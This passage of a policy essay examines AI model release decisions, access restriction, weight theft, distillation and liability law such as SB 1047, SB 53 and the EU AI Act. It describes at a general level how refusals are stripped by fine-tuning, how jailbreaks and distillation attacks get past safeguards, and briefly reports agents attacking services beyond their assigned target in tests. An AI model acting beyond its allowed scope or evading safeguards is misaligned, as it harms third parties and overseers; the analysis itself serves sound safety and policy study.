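Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, says that the company usually tests models before adding safety measures and considers how users might enhance the models. Testing a model without its refusals corresponds to the first half of OpenAI's experiment. The Muse Glimmer card describes no equivalent of the second half, in which OpenAI trained the model to be better at causing harm.

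Meta also relied on marginal risk. In the copy of the card published as Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta reasons that the model was less capable than larger open-weight models and so was unlikely to make new threats possible. The scores in the table are percentages. Those for the two open-weight models come from NVIDIA (2026), and those for the two hosted models come from Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

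| Test | Muse Glimmer (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Spark (hosted) | GPT-5.4 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 63.0 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 | 81.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 77.5 |

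Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese model, on every test, which supports Meta's argument. But Kimi K3 also beat Muse Spark on three of the six tests and GPT-5.4 on four. The scores come from separate rounds of testing and some of the gaps are tiny, so the exact order means little. OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores are not comparable because the company had removed the multiple-choice options. Still, Kimi K3, which anyone can download, answered these questions about as well as two leading companies' hosted models. A developer that uses Kimi K3 as its baseline can release a very capable model and truthfully say that it adds little to what is already available.

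### When the dangerous version is dangerous enough

Worst-case testing can justify releasing a model's weights only while the worst case is tolerable. Once the developer's own fine-tuned version reaches the limit of what is tolerable, the result clearly favors keeping the weights private.

Meta may soon face this problem. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* says the company could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity before it applied its safety measures. Muse Spark 1.1 is a hosted model, so Meta can keep those measures in place. In August 2026, however, Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reported that Meta planned to release version 1.2 with open weights. Meta's policy calls for an updated risk report when a model moves from hosted to open release. If version 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1,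 that report will have to explain which safety measures still work on a copy that Meta does not control.

OpenAI's two grounds for release can conflict. A model above the High capability threshold fails on capability but may pass on marginal risk if an equally dangerous model is already available. The first developer to cross that threshold could pass on marginal risk only if its model were slightly more dangerous than those already available.

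For cybersecurity, this may be only months away. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by 6 to 12 months. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026, so if the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar skill would appear between March and September 2027. The estimates concern general ability and may not hold for hacking. But Wallace and colleagues expected even small open models could reach High if progress continued. They wrote that safe releases would then probably need both new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for certain tasks, and a society better prepared for biological and cyber attacks.

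## Does restricting access make the promise possible?

A developer whose model fails a worst-case test can keep the weights private and sell access instead. Attackers without the weights can't spend ten million dollars fine-tuning them, so this developer can defend a much stronger promise than one who publishes the weights. The developer still can't guarantee safety, because attackers may misuse the service, steal the weights or train their own model on the answers.

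### Four kinds of access

Zhang describes access as a spectrum, from models a company keeps for itself to weights anyone can download. The table compares four arrangements along this spectrum. Querying a model means sending it requests and reading its answers, without changing it.

| Arrangement | What an attacker with $10 million can do | What the developer can do in response |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Remove the refusals cheaply, spend the rest on new skills and run the result in private | Nothing to copies that people already have |
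| Hosted, with fine-tuning | Submit training data that weakens the refusals | Inspect the data, limit the training, test the result and delete it |
| Hosted, queries only | Look for requests that get past the safeguards, or buy answers to train a copy | Watch for abuse, improve the safeguards, close accounts, withdraw the model |
| Hosted, vetted customers only | Bribe, deceive or hack an approved customer | The same, with a known organisation behind each account |

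An attacker can also try to steal the weights of any hosted model.

Attackers can misuse fine-tuning services, as the twenty-cent attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed in 2023. But the developer can test each fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, and a developer that doesn't trust its own tests can stop selling fine-tuning.

### What hosting adds

The developer of a hosted model can see customers' requests. Anthropic requires customers of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company uses this data to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. When somebody finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can look for earlier uses of it, close the accounts responsible and improve its filters for every customer at once.

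A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, even one used by hundreds of millions of people. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Claude Mythos 5, a related model for selected partners. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, but the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws.

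Withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack that has already succeeded. But the hackers who robbed Binance spent months preparing, and if they had used a hosted model for that work, its developer would have had months to notice.

### Why a hosted model carries no guarantee

The chance that a hosted model's developer breaks its promise is at most the sum of three probabilities:

> P(failure) ≤ P(misuse of the service) + P(theft) + P(copying)

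Each term is the chance that an attacker causes a critical harm by that route. The sum is an upper limit on the overall chance, even if the routes overlap, as they would if one group tried all three. A guarantee requires every term to be zero.

Anthropic does not think the first term can be zero today. Before it released Fable 5, the company, two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic still suspected no developer could achieve perfect resistance, and thought somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aimed to make such jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch successful attacks quickly.

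An attacker with $10 million can afford expensive jailbreaks. But he has to keep using the service while the developer watches for him, and if the developer catches him even once, he can lose the access he paid for.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals the weights can do everything described in the earlier sections. He could spend $9 million of the $10 million on the theft and still have far more than he needs to remove the refusals. The damage may be more limited than after an open release if he doesn't share the weights.

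*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, describes how much protection is needed against different kinds of thieves. One category, which happens to match SB 1047's figure, consists of about a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the resources of a state. A criminal group has about ten professionals and up to $1 million. The same $10 million is therefore more dangerous in the hands of an intelligence service than a criminal group, because the service already has spies, legal cover and access to communications networks.

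Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard for its most capable models in May 2025. The standard was designed to stop most thieves, including criminal groups and corporate spies, but Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. Those are the attackers most likely to have $10 million and the skill to use it to modify a model.

One of the measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them takes a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does little to protect customers' privacy or prevent jailbreaks, because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights, but it makes a quick theft over the network much harder.

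There is little public evidence on how well such protection works, and what exists concerns secrets other than model weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that details of Claude Mythos Preview first became known because Anthropic had left them in a publicly accessible database. Hackers had also taken information about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training. Neither lapse exposed any weights, which companies guard more closely than draft announcements, but they show that a developer's security depends on its suppliers as well as its own staff.

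### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its answers (distillation). He can start with a downloaded open-weight model rather than build one from scratch.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary busy customers.

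The US government made broader accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They said the companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and used grey-market intermediaries to hide where the requests came from.

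These accusations come from the companies' competitors and a rival government. ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* reports that China's commerce ministry denied them and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". American developers do learn from Chinese models to some extent. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data for its Inkling model.

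Copying on this scale is well within a $10 million budget. In late 2026, Anthropic charged vetted customers $40 per million tokens of output from Claude Mythos 5.2. At that price, ten billion tokens cost $400,000. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on those tokens costs about $12,000 in computing, as calculated earlier. An attacker could pay even less, since the agencies say the companies saved money by buying subscriptions.

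The copy may not be as good as the original, and it can't learn directly from answers the original refused to give. But the companies wanted reasoning, coding and the ability to carry out long tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Much of a model's hacking skill comes from these general abilities, and an attacker can add the rest by letting the copy practise.

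The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's claim that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 for $5.6 million, saying the figure left out the true cost of data from other companies' models. If they are right, building an equal model from scratch with $10 million and no such data would be harder than DeepSeek's figure suggests. An attacker willing to take data from other companies' models in the same way would not face that difficulty.

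Developers can look for accounts that run day and night, or for many accounts that behave alike. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks and giving suspected copiers less useful answers, for instance by quietly switching them to a weaker model. These measures make copying harder, but they don't help when a copier buys records of honest customers' past conversations, which Tom's Hardware reports some foreign developers have done.

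### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic responded to the limits of its safeguards by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model on April 7, 2026, it said it had no plans for a general release. It gave access to partners in a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to examine their own software and open-source programs. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which output would cost $125 per million tokens.

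Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that such abilities would soon spread to developers who might not deploy them safely. It presented the limited-access programme as a head start for defenders and did not claim that the programme made misuse impossible.

Outsiders were reportedly using Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, says they belonged to a small private chat group that included a worker at an Anthropic contractor. The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

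This breach let the group use the model but did not give them its weights, so they could not fine-tune it. Anthropic could also shut them out once it found them. Still, the vetting had failed to keep out people who apparently spent almost nothing, and monitoring had not stopped them in two weeks.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people probably had access through the approved companies, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. If each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a given year would be about 87 percent. Anthropic made the new partners meet its security requirements first, which should reduce the risk from each, but adding partners still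 increases the overall risk.

Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, that releasing such abilities to the public would require highly robust safeguards. It had not yet developed them, and it knew of no one else who had. By June 12 it had released Fable 5 to the public and was defending the model's safeguards. It had been testing those safeguards for weeks, so it apparently decided to release the model with safeguards that fell short of what it had just called necessary.

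Later restricted and public models were even more closely related. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos. A criminal with a Fable account is therefore already using a model with the dangerous abilities. To use them, he needs a way past the safeguards or somebody else's Mythos account.

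### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions rather than the whole model. On September 1, 2026, when it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, it said a small group of testers would get those functions first. The group included the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the members.

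The wider release began two days later. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers received the model first and that other paying customers would follow, except those on the cheapest paid plan. People on the free plan would not get it either.

Approved defenders would later get the advanced functions through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security work. Its two levels are Daybreak Blue, which offers general models with looser safeguards for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, which offers models trained for security research. Customers at both levels must prove their identity, sign a binding agreement and accept continuous monitoring, according to *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*. Since September they have also needed a hardware security key, a small device they must use to log in, so a stolen password alone is not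 enough.

OpenAI claimed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for a release under its own framework. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs separate filters and reviews activity afterwards, so fewer would succeed in practice. But these are the company's own measurements, and a test on a fixed set of requests does not show how long a well-funded team would need to find new ones that work.

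AISI later tested Astra with its safeguards disabled and found that it could take over a hardened network. Ordinary paying customers use the same model, so the promise that they can't use it for such an attack depends on filters, refusals and account checks.

Vetting customers also doesn't prevent harm that no customer intended. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorised actions by the model as a separate route to severe harm, and SB 1047 also counted damage from a model acting with little human oversight. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a later test that surrounded the assigned target with other services that were easy to break into. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for Daybreak Red, attacked those other services in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for the model it replaced. Extra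 safety instructions reduced the rate to zero, but a failure that never occurred in testing can still occur in use.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few approved customers at first, and by default accepted their automated requests only from approved networks. It also extended early Astra access through Daybreak Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. These decisions enlarged the group with access to Astra's advanced functions within about two months.

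### Between downloading and hosting

Some customers want to run a model on their own computers, perhaps because their data is secret or their connection unreliable. A developer could give the weights only to people it trusts. In February 2023, Meta did this with the first version of Llama, which researchers had to apply to use. About a week later, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked the weights of an older model. Vetting works much better when a developer can cancel access later, which it can't do once someone has a copy of the weights.

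Locked hardware is supposed to solve this problem. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the customer. A protected chip uses a built-in secret key to prove that it is running only approved software. If the proof is valid, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights inside the chip's protected memory. The customer can use the model but cannot read or fine-tune the weights. Nvidia's H100 and several common processors already offer this kind of protection, called confidential computing.

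Hardware protection for a model's weights can fail against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are protected. The team also showed that an attacker could use such keys to undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. A developer that relied on this proof could end up sending its weights to an unprotected machine.

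The attack requires physical access, so it is much harder in a guarded data centre than in a customer's own building. Locked hardware can therefore make a hosted model harder to steal, especially when the model runs on a partner's computers. But a developer cannot yet give an attacker with $10 million a dangerous model on locked hardware and promise that the weights will stay secret. Better hardware might make that promise possible, but chips that customers already have would be as hard to fix as downloaded weights.

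Other arrangements keep the weights on a server but give customers more of what they want. Security companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike can build OpenAI's Daybreak models into their products without giving their own customers direct access to the models. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep their conversations on their own systems while automatic monitoring still checks them. That would address a complaint about privacy, but it was not yet available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2.

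### What restriction costs

Howard's warning about the choice between assurance and access concerned power as well as safety. If only a few companies control the most capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. OpenAI has itself written that advanced defensive abilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its programme then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of the estimated number.

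Both companies reply that limited access is temporary and that they are widening it as their safeguards improve. Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic opened its verification programme to applications from security teams in October, and OpenAI began admitting individual researchers in November. But the companies still decide which applicants to accept, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be less able to complete the process than a bank.

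Restriction also makes outside research harder. The experiments on refusals and missing knowledge described earlier depended on weights that anyone could download and modify. A hosted model's developer decides what researchers may test and can turn away those it expects to be critical. AISI's work shows that outsiders can still run demanding tests if the developer cooperates, even with the safeguards turned off. Researchers without a government behind them have less bargaining power to get that cooperation.

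Supporters of open weights argue that wide access also strengthens defence, because more people can find and repair flaws. Zhang considers this increasingly doubtful for cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while defenders must protect everything and cannot fully trust AI tools that still make mistakes. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. If so, giving defenders a model first is better than giving it to everyone at once, but only if the right defenders are included.

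Customers also come to depend on a few firms and on the government with authority over them. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers lost a product that had done them no harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the company restored worldwide access at the end of June, after more than two weeks. Access to Mythos 5 came back first for a set of American organisations, although Anthropic had partners in more than 15 countries. A foreign power company that relied on Mythos 5 for its defence would have had reason to want its own copy of the weights.

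Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants them to follow a fair and transparent legal process. Such a process would make arbitrary shutdowns less likely, but it would not remove the dependence, because the power to withdraw dangerous models could also be used on useful ones.

### How long the protection lasts

Restricting access, like a safeguard in the weights, loses much of its value once somebody publishes an equally capable model. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best hosted ones, a shorter gap than the six to twelve months in older estimates. AISI estimates that two leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

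Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026, so these lags suggest that an open-weight equivalent will appear between August and November of that year. For Astra, they suggest January to April 2027. These forecasts are rough, since lags measured on past models may not hold for the next ones. In June, Anthropic gave a slightly longer estimate. It expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

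Restricting access might lengthen the lag, because competitors cannot easily copy a model they cannot query. But Anthropic and OpenAI now sell their most capable models to the public with safeguards, so competitors can still learn from most of the answers. Even if a company keeps its own weights private, other developers can shorten the lag by publishing their best models, as Meta has said it will do with Muse Spark 1.2.

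Defenders would have to work fast to repair their software in four months. By June, the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the bottleneck. To fix 10,000 flaws in four months, the software's maintainers would have to fix more than 80 a day, and everyone who uses it would then have to install the updates.

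## What can a law require if no guarantee is available?

Surgeons and bridge builders cannot guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and the law doesn't usually require them to. Some rules make them pay for harm only if they were careless, while others would make them pay even if they were careful. A legislature can choose either standard for AI developers, and its choice determines who bears the loss when a developer's assurance turns out to be wrong.

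Suppose a developer spends $150 million training a model and then publishes the weights. Before release, it spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy to be harmful, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and finds that the copy stays below the developer's danger limit. Eight months later, a criminal gang spends $9 million modifying the model and uses it to sabotage several power companies, causing $600 million in damage. A court accepts that the attack would have failed without the model.

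Under the final text of SB 1047, this would have been a critical harm, and the original developer would have remained responsible for the modified model because the gang spent too little on it to take over that responsibility. Whether the original developer would have to pay depends on the legal standard.

### One loss under four standards

If the law required proof of safety, the developer could publish the weights only after showing that nobody could use them for such an attack. A $2 million test cannot prove what an attacker could achieve with $9 million, so this developer would have had to keep its model private, though a much weaker model might still pass.

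Reasonable assurance is a standard for evidence. Accountants use the phrase for a high but incomplete degree of confidence that a company's books are right. A court would look at what the developer knew on the day of release. The obvious weakness in the developer's evidence is the gap between the $2 million test and the $9 million attack. If the copy's scores had levelled off after the first $200,000, the developer could argue that a bigger budget was unlikely to change much. If the scores were still rising at the end of the test, the developer had little basis for assurance.

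Reasonable care is a standard for conduct. To apply it, American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it could be expected to prevent. On this approach, the developer should have taken the precaution if

> B < Δp × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, Δp is how much it lowers the chance of the loss, and L is the size of the loss. Raising the test budget to $9 million would have cost another $7 million. Against a loss of $600 million, that is worth paying if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

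But a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. The power companies would also have to show that a larger test would probably have revealed the danger, and that a sensible developer would then have kept the weights private. If they couldn't, they would bear the $600 million themselves.

Under strict liability, the developer pays the $600 million no matter how careful it was. The court still has to decide whether the model caused the loss, but not whether the developer's tests were adequate.

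### The dispute over "reasonable"

Much of the argument in 2024 was about which of these standards SB 1047 contained. Three critics, Howard, the AI Alliance and Jessica Taylor, read it as demanding something close to proof. Scott Alexander discussed Taylor's objection in *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a spring version of the bill.

The bill required "reasonable assurance", which Alexander described as a legal term for having "jumped through the right number of hoops". He expected the hoops to be tests like those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already ran. He agreed that Taylor would be right if the bill required literal proof. The threat of perjury did not worry him, because perjury means deliberate lying. As a doctor, he signs medical leave forms under the same penalty without fearing prison if a diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

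The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a similar answer about the bill's final text. Everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care. A driver who causes a crash by speeding through a stop sign has to pay for the damage, but drivers don't have to prove beforehand that a journey will be safe. Victims could already sue a developer that negligently released a dangerous model. In his view, the bill mainly added published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers and a clear role for the state's attorney general.

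Alexander and Mowshowitz read the wording correctly, but Alexander understated how hard the standard was to meet. For a model with downloadable weights, a court would also want tests of a maliciously fine-tuned copy, and hardly any developer had reported running such tests by March 2026.

Alexander also thought that outsiders could change a model's character but not its "fundamental intelligence". He conceded that someone might spend tens of millions of dollars making another company's model smarter, but he called this weird. He expected a judge to interpret the bill sensibly in such a case, though he still wanted it clarified. DeepSeek has since turned V3 into R1 for a small fraction of that sum, which makes the case seem less weird.

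The critics and these two defenders agreed on the most important point for open models, which was that the law could stop some releases. Alexander accepted that once models could help build nuclear weapons or carry out $500 million hacks, companies would be unable to publish them until somebody invented a safeguard that users could not remove. He thought this sounded good. Mowshowitz wrote that if Meta could not take reasonable care with a dangerous model, it had a real problem to solve before releasing it. The critics had therefore predicted this effect correctly, but they and the bill's defenders disagreed about whether the public would be worse off without those models.

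### Can it be reasonable to release weights whose safeguards will come off?

A developer that publishes weights today knows that people can remove the model's refusals for a few dollars. It cannot count those refusals as a precaution against anyone who has the weights, so it has to take care earlier, when it decides whether to publish.

Publishing a model without a guarantee may still be a reasonable and careful decision if the developer has done its best to train a copy to cause harm, and that copy adds little to what people can do with other free models.

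The hard case is a model that would add a serious danger, where the only effective precaution is to keep the weights private. B is everything people lose by not having the model, including research, competition and the privacy of running it themselves. If publishing the weights raises the chance of the $600 million attack by 5 percentage points, it adds $30 million to the expected loss, and a popular open model could easily be worth more than that to its users. A court might then accept the release as reasonable, even though the developer knew that the refusals would fail.

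The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a weapon that would kill 10,000 people. Raising the chance of such an attack by 5 percentage points adds 500 expected deaths, and it is hard to think of a benefit from downloadable weights that would justify them. A reasonable-care standard therefore allows the release of some dangerous models, but it becomes much stricter as the possible harm grows.

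The developer could also argue that criminals caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, but less so when the crime was foreseeable, as it arguably was here. Another defence is that its competitors behave no better. SB 1047 made comparison with similar developers relevant but not conclusive. If few developers test maliciously trained copies of their models, each can look as careful as the rest, so a court that gave this comparison much weight would reward the whole industry for not testing.

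### Should the developer pay however careful it was?

Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that a developer should have to pay for the harm its model causes even if it wasn't careless. Nobody knows how to make the most advanced models reliably safe, so a developer can take every recognised precaution and still cause a catastrophe. Victims will find it extremely hard to prove carelessness if nobody had thought of a better precaution at the time. A developer that has to pay either way has a reason to look for better precautions.

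Critics usually object that strict liability discourages innovation. Weil replied that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. If the developer in the example estimates a 2 percent chance of the $600 million loss, its expected liability is $12 million, and it should release the model only if the release is worth at least $12 million to it.

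This reply works much better for hosted models than for open ones. Customers of a hosted model pay for the benefit they get, but people who download weights usually pay nothing. The developer of an open model would bear all the losses and receive a small part of the gains, so it might withhold a model that was worth releasing. A legislature could accept the loss of such models for the sake of safety, but it should take that loss into account.

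The legal basis is also a problem. American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Weil relied on the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which applies this rule to activities that remain highly risky "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors". The gang is one of those actors, and it caused the damage on purpose, so the rule fits a model that runs out of control better than one that criminals have modified. A legislature would probably have to write a new rule to make the developer pay for the gang's attack.

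No rule can make a company pay more than it has, so a company worth $5 billion loses no more from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $5 billion one. Weil proposed that courts award large punitive damages after smaller accidents that came close to catastrophe, and that developers be required to buy insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. An insurer would then also have to be satisfied with the model. He also criticised SB 1047 for basing its civil penalties on the cost of training rather than on risk. In the example, a first violation could bring a penalty of at most $15 million, on top of damages.

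Illinois legislators have considered the opposite approach. As first introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it and report its test results. The bill defines a critical harm as at least $1 billion of damage, or 100 deaths or serious injuries. Read literally, it would protect a qualifying developer from paying for a $1 billion disaster but not for the $600 million loss in the example.

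### What the law requires now

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and penalise false statements and broken commitments. None of these states has chosen any of the four standards.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for these documents. A developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

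The loss in the example falls outside SB 53 for two reasons. It is below $1 billion, and a person directed the attack. The law counts a cyberattack only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July version was broader, because it included models that could "assist in a cyberattack" and counted the total damage from a whole scheme. Under the enacted text, the developer would not have to report the gang's attack to the state if nobody was hurt.

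SB 53 also has no rule like SB 1047's on derivatives. Its threshold of 10^26 FLOP includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies", and other people become frontier developers only if they use that much computing themselves. That much computing costs about $200 million at the November 2026 rental price, so neither the gang, which spent $9 million, nor an honest company that spent $150 million would have duties under the law.

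The original developer may still have to think about what others will do to its model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, so the danger from publishing modifiable weights is arguably a deployment risk. If so, the developer's framework should cover it. But SB 53 doesn't require a developer to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy.

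A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, one six-hundredth of the loss in the example. This creates a bad incentive to be vague, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to simulate a $10 million attack. However, SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the power companies could still sue for negligence and use the published framework as evidence. Wharton's *SB 53* describes the law as favouring transparency over liability, but for a modified model it is more accurate to say the law leaves liability to the courts.

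New York's bill was initially closer to SB 1047. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the version the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its test of causation was narrower than California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Harm from a $9 million attack by strangers might not meet that test.

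Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It counts fine-tuning the same way SB 53 does, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's financial regulator can write further rules, so the details may still change.

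Illinois added outside checks with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on what it finds. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with California, New York and parts of the European Union's AI Act, which rely on what developers report about themselves.

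The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer keeps its promises, but does not have to judge whether they are good enough. In the example, the auditor could confirm that the developer spent $2 million on testing, as its framework required, without considering whether that was enough. Illinois uses the same definitions as California, so the $600 million loss would fall outside the Illinois law too.

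Of the four, only the European Union has an explicit rule for making a modifier responsible. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047 set its threshold at nearly the same fraction. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third costs about $68 million at the November price, so the gang's $9 million falls far below the threshold.

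If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies. For the most capable models it is a third of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $7 million. The gang would exceed this threshold and become a provider under European law, though it would presumably not file the required paperwork. A modifier who stays below the threshold has none of a provider's duties, but that alone does not make the original developer liable for what the modifier does.

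The EU requires the original developer of a model that poses "systemic risk" to test the model, including by attacking it, and to assess and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice specifically mentions fine-tuning attacks, and companies that sign it agree to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release a model. An open-weight developer would struggle to meet that commitment by training the model to refuse harmful requests, and would have to rely on the model's limited abilities instead.

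| Law | Modified versions | When the modifier takes over | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Covered indirectly at most, as a risk of deployment | After using more than 10^26 FLOP itself | That it published a risk framework and followed it |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's approach | Probably as in California | Much the same as in California |
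| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties from 2028) | As in California | As in California | The same, with a yearly independent audit |
| European Union, AI Act | Part of the risk the original developer must assess | Normally after using a third of the original training compute | That it has assessed and reduced systemic risks |

### A statement a developer could defend

None of these laws requires a developer to state what an attacker with a particular budget could do to its model, but a developer could do so voluntarily. A statement for a moderately capable open model might read as follows, with all figures invented.

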